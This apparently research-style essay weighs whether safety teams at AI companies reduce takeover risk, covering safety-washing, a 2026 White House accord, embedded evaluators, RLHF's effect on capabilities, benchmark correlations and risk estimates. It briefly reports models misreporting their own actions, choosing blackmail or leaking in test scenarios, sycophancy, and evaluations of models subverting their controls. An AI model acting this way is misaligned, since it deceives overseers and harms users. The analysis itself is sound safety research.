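A reputation for safety could plausibly reach recruits this way, but nobody has counted how many engineers applied because of it or how many would otherwise have gone to a more careful employer. Some of the people it attracts will be worried about AI, and they may push the company in a better direction.

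If a safety team earns a company goodwill, the company should lose some of that goodwill when it breaks the team up. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, said Google fired her after she criticised its approach to minority hiring and the biases in its AI systems. Google then fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with her. The scandal made many observers doubt that corporate AI ethics programmes in general were genuine. Google lost credibility, but so did every other company with such a programme, which must have reduced the damage to Google.

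The financial evidence from OpenAI is weaker still. By the end of September 2026, soon after the report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Investors do not seem to have been put off, but a valuation depends on so many other things that the report could have lowered it substantially without this being visible. OpenAI's denial of the report suggests that someone there thought the story could hurt the company.

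There is indirect evidence that outsiders infer too much from a company's safety staff, and a plausible account of how this could help the company hire. It is unknown whether customers or investors put less pressure on a company because it employs safety staff. Nobody has shown that a company took more risk as a result, let alone that the added risk outweighed the risk its staff removed.

### The White House accord

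The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the best available test of the argument about regulators. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page pact with President Trump on September 29, 2026, after a summer of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing".

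The companies agreed on dates in December. SpaceX is now on the list in place of xAI, which it owns. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that by December 31, 2026, each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By then the companies are also to announce how they will introduce controls to keep their models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and by then each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

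The promise of an internal safety team changes little at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which already had safety teams. It could matter more at SpaceX, given xAI's record. But the published commitment doesn't specify the team's size, budget or powers, so SpaceX could probably meet it with the two or three safety staff xAI had in 2025.

People drew opposite conclusions from the pact. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu writes that he treated the matter as settled. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the layers of auditing and controls and stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. So executives do cite safety arrangements when they talk to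 the government, as the objection predicts. At the signing, they talked more about controls and audits than about the people who would run them.

It is harder to judge whether the government pressed them less as a result. Basu's account supports the objection, describing the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to the industry's most alarming run of safety failures so far. But the pressure continued after the companies signed. Two weeks later the administration's AI task force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The December deadlines came from a meeting with the same task force, and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

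The government might well have done nothing even if the companies had had no teams or auditors to promise, since Trump vowed on the day of the signing not to "stifle" the technology. If so, the promise displaced very little pressure. A government that was about to pass a strict law and accepted safety teams instead would be a much better example for the sceptics.

Researchers could at least check whether the companies do what they promised. After the White House collected eight voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, researchers broke them into 30 indicators and used public information to score 16 companies. For the new accord, useful indicators would include how many people work on the internal team, how much compute it has and whether it can delay a release. Checking only whether the team exists would repeat the mistake that sceptics fear outsiders will make, which is to treat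 having a safety team as evidence that a company is safe.

#### Joining a team the company has already promised

Suppose SpaceX offers a worried researcher a place on its new team. The company will probably announce a team by the deadline whoever is on it, so the researcher's decision mostly affects who fills one of the seats. Outsiders will get most of the reassurance either way, but the quality of the work depends on who joins. The objection that joining makes the company look safer than it is would be much stronger if the company were creating the team only because this researcher was available.

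Well-known people still have some reason to worry about making the company look safer than it is. Announcing that a respected researcher had joined would give the company credibility that hiring an unknown engineer would not, and if every respected candidate refused, the company would have to appoint people whom journalists could easily recognize as unqualified. A well-known researcher could reduce the problem by staying out of the publicity and by asking, before accepting, what the team may stop and whether its members may publicly correct false descriptions of their work. If the company refused to allow such corrections, that would be some evidence that it wanted the researcher for publicity.

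### Outside evaluators with inside access

Publicity can mislead people about a company's safety only while outsiders cannot check it. For most of the industry's history, outsiders could test a finished model but could not observe how its developer built it or used it internally. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having "embedded" evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and would check whether the company kept its safety commitments.

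Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture the same month, and both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and must be independent, so they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

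Six METR employees had started work at Anthropic by mid-October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace, and kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

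METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing such details could make the race worse, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

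This arrangement is more than decoration because METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are not seeing. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions, except where noted.

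An outside review can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) released its original review of part of an Anthropic risk report and an updated version that accounted for expected changes to the report. An appendix describes the differences between the two versions.

#### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic. In November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on terms that appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger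 pledge. A company can measure itself against the easier of two promises without saying anything false.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for disputes and conflicts of interest. Two of the evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, gave their own accounts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Readers can use these accounts to compare OpenAI's arrangement with the one at Anthropic.

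| Evaluator | Host | Time and staff | What it examines | What it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | six people | risks, with employee-like access | its conclusions, and whether Anthropic redacted anything important |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | six people for four months | whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | its reports, and the limits on its access |
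| Transluce | OpenAI | six weeks | how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | its findings, and the conditions it works under |

Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency", and it soon used that right. On December 4, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. The narrower scope weakens the pilot, but Apollo's disclosure makes the pilot much less useful for safety-washing. If OpenAI cites Apollo's presence as proof of scrutiny, critics can point to Apollo's own description of how limited that scrutiny was.

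Safety staff rarely have a comparable right. An employee who publicly contradicted the company's account of its safety work might well lose their job, and the October dismissals at OpenAI followed a dispute over contact with METR. But if the company's rules allow staff to talk to an evaluator, they can make the evaluator's work more useful by saying which records to ask for. An evaluator who knows nothing about the company's systems may spend weeks examining the wrong ones.

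#### Who can remove the evaluator

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies the safety-washing objection to the evaluators. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client, Gyges writes, would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges finds the suggestion that METR could be a meaningful check suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight.

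Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack the authority of the bank supervisors Amodei compared them to. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's power comes from what it can publish, so a company that stopped caring about its reputation could end the arrangement and accept a few days of bad headlines. The charge of evasion is less convincing, because a company that wanted only to look safe would have had little reason to let the evaluators disclose how much it had redacted.

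The weakness is worst at the kind of company Shlegeris has in mind. Voluntary checks reach only the developers who agree to them, and xAI was not among the four that took part in METR's exercise in early 2026. The accord covers xAI's owner, SpaceX, which is due to hire an auditor by the end of the year. But SpaceX will choose that auditor, and the White House statement does not specify what the auditor may see or publish. If the contract lets the auditor neither publish without SpaceX's approval nor disclose what SpaceX withheld, outsiders should give the company little credit for signing it.

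## Whether safety work speeds up AI capabilities

Safety staff could add to the danger if their work brings very capable AI systems closer, even if nobody uses them for publicity. Rogero thinks this usually happens, arguing that most safety work at the leading companies enables or excuses further scaling without addressing the hard problems of alignment, and that a company will use any finding that can make its models more powerful. 80,000 Hours agrees that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up development and leave everyone less time to reduce the risk. But it makes a partial exception for jobs aimed directly at preventing a catastrophe, which it expects to speed up development less than most jobs do, and in some cases to slow it down.

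Safety work could speed up development in three ways. A safety technique may make models more useful. A safer product may earn more money, which pays for building the next model. People who entered the field to work on safety may move into capabilities work or help colleagues who do it. The best-documented example of the first two is a training method that began as alignment research.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

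A language model that has only had its main training continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, teaches it to give the kind of answer people want. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method lets people teach a goal they can recognise but could not write down as a rule.

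Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 for safety reasons. Having people judge a model's behaviour seemed the simplest plausible basis for alignment, and more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people judge, needed the same techniques. In early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a family of language models trained this way. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* pointed out that a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) performed as well as a model with 175 billion, so people who cared only about capabilities should be interested too. ChatGPT followed that November, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

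Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed it anyway as it became more important. He also argued that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study how it fails. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days.

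#### The argument over ChatGPT

One commenter on Christiano's post was baffled by the claim about revenue, given ChatGPT's recent impact. RLHF gave developers fine control over a chatbot and let them stop it from saying controversial things, which the commenter considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. The commenter put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of that impact. Christiano thought the free, simple chat interface mattered more than RLHF, and that people had not noticed how good the underlying models already were.

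The two disagreed less once they compared numbers. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano, who defended the work, thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter thought 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go directly towards building such systems and because ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both estimates are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was one part of it.

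The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as a natural experiment. Sydney had apparently been trained without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess about Microsoft's methods, and it behaved so badly in early 2023 that the commenter called it economically unviable. Someone else replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since older models without RLHF repeated themselves less.

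It is harder to settle whether RLHF would have been developed anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues against assuming so, on the grounds that markets find good ideas quickly only under heavy competition, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. Christiano thought another team at OpenAI would have developed RLHF, but a commenter replied that the leader of that team also had safety motives.

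Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. That is a good answer, but it also means that starting early can add to the harm as well as the benefit. The early start improved safety less than Christiano had hoped. The more ambitious methods that were supposed to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than expected, so researchers could have worked on something else until those models were available.

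RLHF probably sped up AI development somewhat, mostly by helping to turn existing models into a product that attracted money. 80,000 Hours similarly expects larger models, better data and better algorithms to contribute most directly to progress. It expects adjustments after the main training to contribute less, except by making good products that attract investment.

Rogero has since extended this criticism to other kinds of safety research. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, relies on building systems as good as human researchers. Companies can use tests for dangerous abilities as training targets, and a better understanding of how models work inside could suggest ways to make them more efficient. These routes are plausible, but Rogero offers no example as clear as RLHF.

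### Benchmarks that rise with capabilities

Much safety research aims to raise scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. If more capable models score higher on that benchmark anyway, a project labelled "safety" may be capabilities research. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues that shares its title with the older blog post on misleading publicity, measured how often this happens.

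Ren and colleagues evaluated 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and common sense. Models that do well on one of these usually do well on the rest, so a single weighted combination of the 12 captured about 71% of the variation between models. They used this combination as each model's capabilities score, then correlated the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

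| Benchmark (a higher score is safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
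| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting tricks that get forbidden answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capabilities. MT-Bench is the closest to RLHF's goal, since both reward answers that people like. As capabilities rose, scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics also rose, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave often fell. The scoring method could matter as much as the subject. One common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%.

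These figures describe how safety scores change as models improve, not how safety research changes models. Sycophancy gets worse with scale, so Ren and colleagues give some reason to think the company would not have fixed it just by building a bigger model. But the correlation does not show whether the fix will help sales. Jailbreak resistance does not rise with capabilities, and businesses will still pay for a chatbot that is hard to trick. The measure therefore helps to detect safety techniques that are really capabilities techniques, but it is nearly useless for judging whether safety work speeds up capabilities by raising revenue.

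Later work supports the general finding, with some exceptions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. In one widely used bias test, for example, models read about a man and a woman who go to the gym together and are asked which one is strong, when the text does not say. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and scores on this test were more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more reliably also tended to refuse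 harmless ones, so these scores measured something other than general ability.

The evidence on AI agents is thinner. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more general knowledge were better at completing tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour, across 21 models). Across 40 models, the correlation with safe behaviour was weaker, at −0.16, though the difference could be due to chance. On this evidence, a developer cannot assume that smarter agents will be either safer or more dangerous.

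*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes funding only safety projects whose correlation with capabilities stays below a threshold. This could discourage the most obvious relabelling of capabilities work as safety work. But Ren's method compares benchmark scores across many existing models, and a new project may not have a benchmark yet. A project could also pass by choosing a scoring method that gives a lower correlation, as the two calibration measures suggest.

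### Safety training that makes models worse

Some safety work reduces capabilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them less safe, and that later safety training restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training, and proposes a training method meant to avoid it.

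When a new method removes the loss of capability caused by safety training, its effect depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. A careful developer would have done the training anyway and accepted the loss, so the method gives it a more capable model. An unconcerned developer would probably have skipped the training, so its model becomes safer but no more capable. Safety measures that reduce capability less may therefore speed up careful companies more than careless ones.

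*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes a related effect, that alignment problems may hold back capabilities because nobody can make full use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system for automated research. Safety staff who solve such a problem remove an obstacle. At a company with strict rules, a good monitoring system might allow leaders to use a powerful model. An unconcerned developer would use the model anyway, so the same monitor would make less difference to that decision. The developer would still gain from a solution if the problem was hurting its own work, for instance because the model kept deleting files.

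### People who move to capabilities work

Trainees are the easiest group to track. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, surveyed its alumni in 2024. Three who had finished the full programme before the winter of 2023–24 chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" to describe their work (*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*). One of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from its main body of text. About 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

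Both figures come from the programme itself, and alumni may count a job as safety even when much of its value goes to a product. Even so, few people seem to move into capabilities compared with the number who stay in safety. Suppose a programme trains 100 people, of whom 80 go into safety and 20 into capabilities. If the safety field has 600 people and capabilities research has 10,000, the programme enlarges safety by about 13% and capabilities by 0.2%. The 10,000 is invented, but capabilities research would have to be very small, or those 20 people unusually productive, for the two effects to be similar in size.

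A few people can have a much larger effect than the average suggests. Christiano thinks the strongest argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train large language models, rather than that they invented RLHF. Dario Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that the team wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, and so worked on building larger ones. Those models led to GPT-3, and several of the people involved later founded Anthropic. A survey of recent trainees would not capture effects like these. Such effects are also hard to repeat, because few people were trying to build very large language models in 2019, and every leading company is now.

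People can also drift into capabilities work without deciding to. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles, and it advises staff to watch for changes to a job that remove the effect they took it for. The danger is greater at an unconcerned developer, where a manager may think a safety researcher would obviously be more useful spending a few months on the next product.

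### The overhang argument

Some people think that speeding up AI progress now could slow the later, more dangerous stage. If progress pauses while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, developers will have a large stock of unused computing power when progress resumes, and capabilities may jump. 80,000 Hours calls this a hardware overhang. The jump would leave less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

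Christiano applies the argument to money and public awareness. Without RLHF, Christiano argues, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up suddenly. Christiano would also prefer that training the first transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending that starts lower has more room to increase suddenly. This reasoning rests on the view that most useful safety work will happen on models close to the dangerous level, so time gained early is worth less than time gained late. Christiano thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of delay.

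Researchers disagree about whether safety research depends on advances in AI capabilities. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* contrasts the view that it does with the view that theory and weaker models are enough. If safety depends on capabilities, the paper suggests, important safety papers should cluster around the release of leading models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it, and so learn less from every generation, including the late ones. A race also pulls people away from safety and into competing.

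The overhang argument works best when the unused resource grows whether or not AI products succeed. That was more plausible when most advanced chips went to other uses. Once chatbot revenue started to fund data centres, a less successful chatbot would also have meant fewer chips, and so a smaller overhang. This makes the argument harder to use in defence of RLHF, because the more money RLHF brought in, the less of the computing power would have built up without it.

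The argument is also a weak excuse for one team at one company. If ten people delay their employer by a few days, its rivals will keep using their own chips, and hardly any overhang will form.

### Whether a small team can be too small to matter

Christiano also argues that safety research probably contributes little to total capabilities progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, are not trying to speed things up, and work where each extra person adds less than the last. An adviser quoted anonymously by 80,000 Hours reasons similarly about capabilities jobs. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had about 6,000 authors in 2021, so one more researcher adds about one part in 6,000. 80,000 Hours is wary of such reasoning because people could use it to justify unethical work. The fraction is also doubtful, since most of those authors did not help build the most advanced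 models.

If ten safety staff at a company with 1,000 researchers each contributed a tenth as much to capabilities as a colleague who works only on capabilities, together they would add about 0.1% to the company's pace. That is about nine hours of extra progress a year.

A small team's effect on safety need not be as small as its effect on the company's speed. The ten may be 1% of the researchers and still do nearly all of the company's work on misalignment. In that case, removing them would slow the company by nine hours a year and end almost all of its safety work. This is more likely at an unconcerned developer than at one with hundreds of safety staff. But if ten people cannot do much about a problem this hard, their benefit may be as small as the harm from speeding up the company. Whether they do more good than harm depends on how much risk they remove for each hour of progress they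 add.

If others would have developed a method like RLHF anyway, the safety team that developed it did less harm by speeding up capabilities, but also less good. A team's small size is also weak evidence that any particular project won't speed up capabilities. A handful of people developed RLHF, and the average safety researcher's effect on capabilities would have been a poor estimate of theirs.

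### What an unconcerned developer would adopt

The effect of safety research depends on who uses it. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* makes this point about technical work in general, including alignment. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* applies it to competition between AI companies ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). The post argues that without regulation, cautious companies will adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead, so the leading company is more likely to be reckless. According to the post, the weakest premise is that safer companies develop more slowly. RLHF is a reason to doubt that premise, since it is a safety method that helped its adopters compete.

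If the argument is right, it is a reason against publishing expensive safeguards that only careful companies will use, and for putting safety staff inside careless companies, where they can get safeguards adopted that otherwise would not be. But an unconcerned developer will readily adopt only the safety work that also helps its product, so the staff's choice of projects matters more there than at a careful company.

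| Kind of work | Example | What the company would do without safety staff | Main effect of doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only safety | reviewing internal AI activity for signs of sabotage | probably nothing | less risk, almost no speed-up |
| Helps safety and the product | training agents to report honestly what they did | something similar, once customers complain | an earlier fix, and earlier sales |
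| Helps mainly the product | making answers more pleasant, or cutting needless refusals | the same work, perhaps a little later | a better product sooner |

Work that helps only safety is the easiest to defend against the criticism that safety teams speed up capabilities, because the company is unlikely to do it without them and it brings in no revenue. Product work earns the team more goodwill, but this is worth having only if the team uses it to secure measures that the company would otherwise refuse. A team that spent a year improving the model's answers in return for a promise of chips would be making a bad deal if the company breaks such promises.

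Work that improves both safety and capabilities needs the closest scrutiny. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported what it had done, so a fix for that would have reduced a real danger and also let the company sell a more capable model sooner. A developer unconcerned about the risk would want the fix too, and its product team would probably look for one without being asked, so safety staff who found it first would mostly just make it available earlier.

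Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that look good to people, including some that are bad. Critics worry that it hides problems companies would otherwise have had to fix properly. Christiano replies that companies with a visible problem would just use RLHF later, or a cruder fix, and that researchers can still study models trained without it. His reply seems right about an unconcerned developer, which has no plan for a deeper fix that RLHF could interrupt. Its product team will probably stop working on honesty when customers stop complaining, so safety staff would add more by testing for the false reports that customers cannot catch.

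## How much risk a small team might remove

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much takeover risk a small safety team removes at an unconcerned developer. The nearest figures are for the whole field of AI safety, or for one extra person joining it. They are rough, but they show the assumptions needed to conclude that ten safety staff are much better than none.

### Published estimates

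The most hopeful figure comes from an online argument about whether AI systems could do most alignment work. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that takeover risk would fall from 50% to 5% if people did a very good job of "huge amounts of prosaic and relatively unenlightened ML research" at the right time. Such research consists of ordinary machine-learning experiments, without a deep new theory of how AI systems come to have goals. Much of it would be far easier with powerful AI systems to experiment on.

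The fall of 45 percentage points therefore depends on an enormous effort, good execution and good timing. A team of ten or thirty would supply a small fraction of that effort. Even the whole field is small by this standard, since Olson reckons the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Greenblatt's opponent also thought the estimate of a 90% cut couldn't be right, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together and mistakes in controlling the AI systems would add risk.

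In 2023, Nikola Jurkovic estimated how much one person working on AI safety reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe. Jurkovic assumed that the field had 350 people, that its ideal size was 100,000, and that reaching that size would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. If each extra person adds less than the last, along a logarithmic curve, the next person to join cuts the risk by 49 in a million. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people cut the risk by 10 points, with each new person contributing equally, each would cut it by 10 in a million. In a third model, Jurkovic assumed that the existing 350 people already cut the risk by 10 points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction. The average person then cuts the risk by 286 in a million, and the median person by 31 in a million.

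*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026), which took its author a couple of hours, divides the field's total expected effect by the number of researchers. The middle estimate assumes a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers together cut the risk by 5 percentage points, which is an expected cut of 10 in a million per researcher. The low estimate assumes a 1% chance that 10,000 researchers cut it by 1 point, or 0.01 in a million each.

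Taylor (2022), in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, also divided the field's effect by its size. Taylor gave the field a 10% chance of averting disaster in cases where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work might plausibly help. A commenter objected that this gives the average effect of a researcher, while a person deciding whether to join needs the marginal effect, the difference one more researcher makes. The marginal effect is smaller, because 1,000 researchers probably have much less than twice the chance of success that 500 have. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort cuts risk by a fixed proportion, perhaps 5–10%. Taylor accepted the point and added a correction.

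*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a post by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, builds a calculator on that suggestion. It assumes a 5% cut per doubling. In its estimate, a new graduate would do about 1.7 years' worth of an average researcher's work before human-level AI arrived, and 30% of that work would not have happened otherwise. The post values this contribution as equivalent to donating $13.6 million to charity over the career. Given the post's cost of saving a life and its count of 90 billion present and future people, that implies a risk reduction of roughly 0.03 in a million. In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the post had used 0.75% as the group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, when the real figure was 25%. Correcting this raises the risk reduction to about 1 in a million.

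| Estimate | Main assumption | Risk removed per person, in chances per million |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, diminishing returns | 100,000 people would remove 20 points | 49 |
| Jurkovic, straight line | growing from 350 to 10,000 people removes 10 points | 10 |
| Jurkovic, unequal talent | 350 people already remove 10 points | 286 on average, 31 for the median person |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, middle case | 50% chance that 2,500 people remove 5 points | 10 |
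| The same post, low case | 1% chance that 10,000 people remove 1 point | 0.01 |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* | 5% cut per doubling, for a beginner | 0.03 as published, about 1 when corrected |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some are averages, some are marginal, and only the last accounts for work that somebody else would have done. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), Rogero gives no number but does not expect one extra researcher at a leading company to improve the odds substantially. All the figures in the table are consistent with that, since the largest is less than a thirtieth of a percentage point.

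### Setting the benefit against the harm

None of these estimates subtracts the harm that safety staff might do by speeding up AI or by making their employer look safer than it is. A simple formula includes both:

**net effect = r × f − a − l**

Here *r* is the risk of catastrophe from this company without the team, and *f* is the fraction of that risk the team removes. The team adds risk *a* by accelerating AI and risk *l* by lending the company legitimacy. A positive result means the team makes a catastrophe less likely.

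The numbers in this paragraph are illustrative. Suppose that *r* is 20% and *f* is 5%. The team then removes 1 percentage point of risk, or about 0.03 points for each of 30 people. Suppose also that each month by which dangerous AI arrives sooner adds 0.2 points, because researchers and governments have less time to prepare. A team that makes it arrive five months sooner cancels its whole benefit.

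For a team of 30 to remove 1 point, each member would have to remove about 330 chances in a million, nearly seven times Jurkovic's figure for the next person to join the field. At Jurkovic's figure of 49 in a million each, the team would remove only 0.15 points, which makes *f* about 0.7%, and three weeks of acceleration would cancel that reduction. Most of the 5% therefore depends on the argument that the published figures are too low for this purpose, since they describe an extra person in a field that already exists, while these 30 would be working where hardly anyone else is.

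In a middle case, the team causes the loss of one month and adds 0.2 points of risk through legitimacy, so it removes a net 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. The table changes one input at a time from this case to show which matters most.

| Input and middle value | Lower value, net effect | Higher value, net effect | Where the sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*, 20% | 5%, −0.15 points | 40%, +1.6 points | 8% |
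| *f*, 5% | 0.5%, −0.3 points | 10%, +1.6 points | 2% |
| *a*, one month (0.2 points) | one day, +0.79 points | five months, −0.2 points | four months |
| *l*, 0.2 points | none, +0.8 points | 1 point, −0.2 points | 0.8 points |

Any of the four can change the sign of the answer, though *r* probably matters less than it seems to. A lost month and false reassurance both do more harm if AI is very dangerous than if it is fairly safe. If *a* and *l* are proportional to *r*, the level of danger affects the size of the answer but not its sign, so someone who thinks takeover risk is 2% and someone who thinks it is 50% can agree about whether the team helps. With these numbers, a lost month adds 1% of the original risk, so a team that adds no legitimacy does net good if it removes more than 1% of that risk for every month lost because of it.

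The acceleration term depends mostly on the team's choice of projects. At the earlier rough figure of nine hours a year for ten people, 30 people would speed their company up by a little over a day a year. Even if the whole field sped up by that much, the risk would rise by less than 0.01 points. A team that produced something as commercially useful as ChatGPT would add between 0.05 and 0.2 points, based on Christiano's range of one to four weeks for ChatGPT's effect. A team that removed 1 point would still reduce risk overall, but a team that removed 0.15 points might not.

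The input most likely to decide the answer is therefore *f*, because informed people disagree about it so widely. Multiplying the published figures by 30 people and dividing by an *r* of 20% gives values of *f* from about 4% to almost zero. The legitimacy term is just as uncertain, unless the company would have announced a team anyway.

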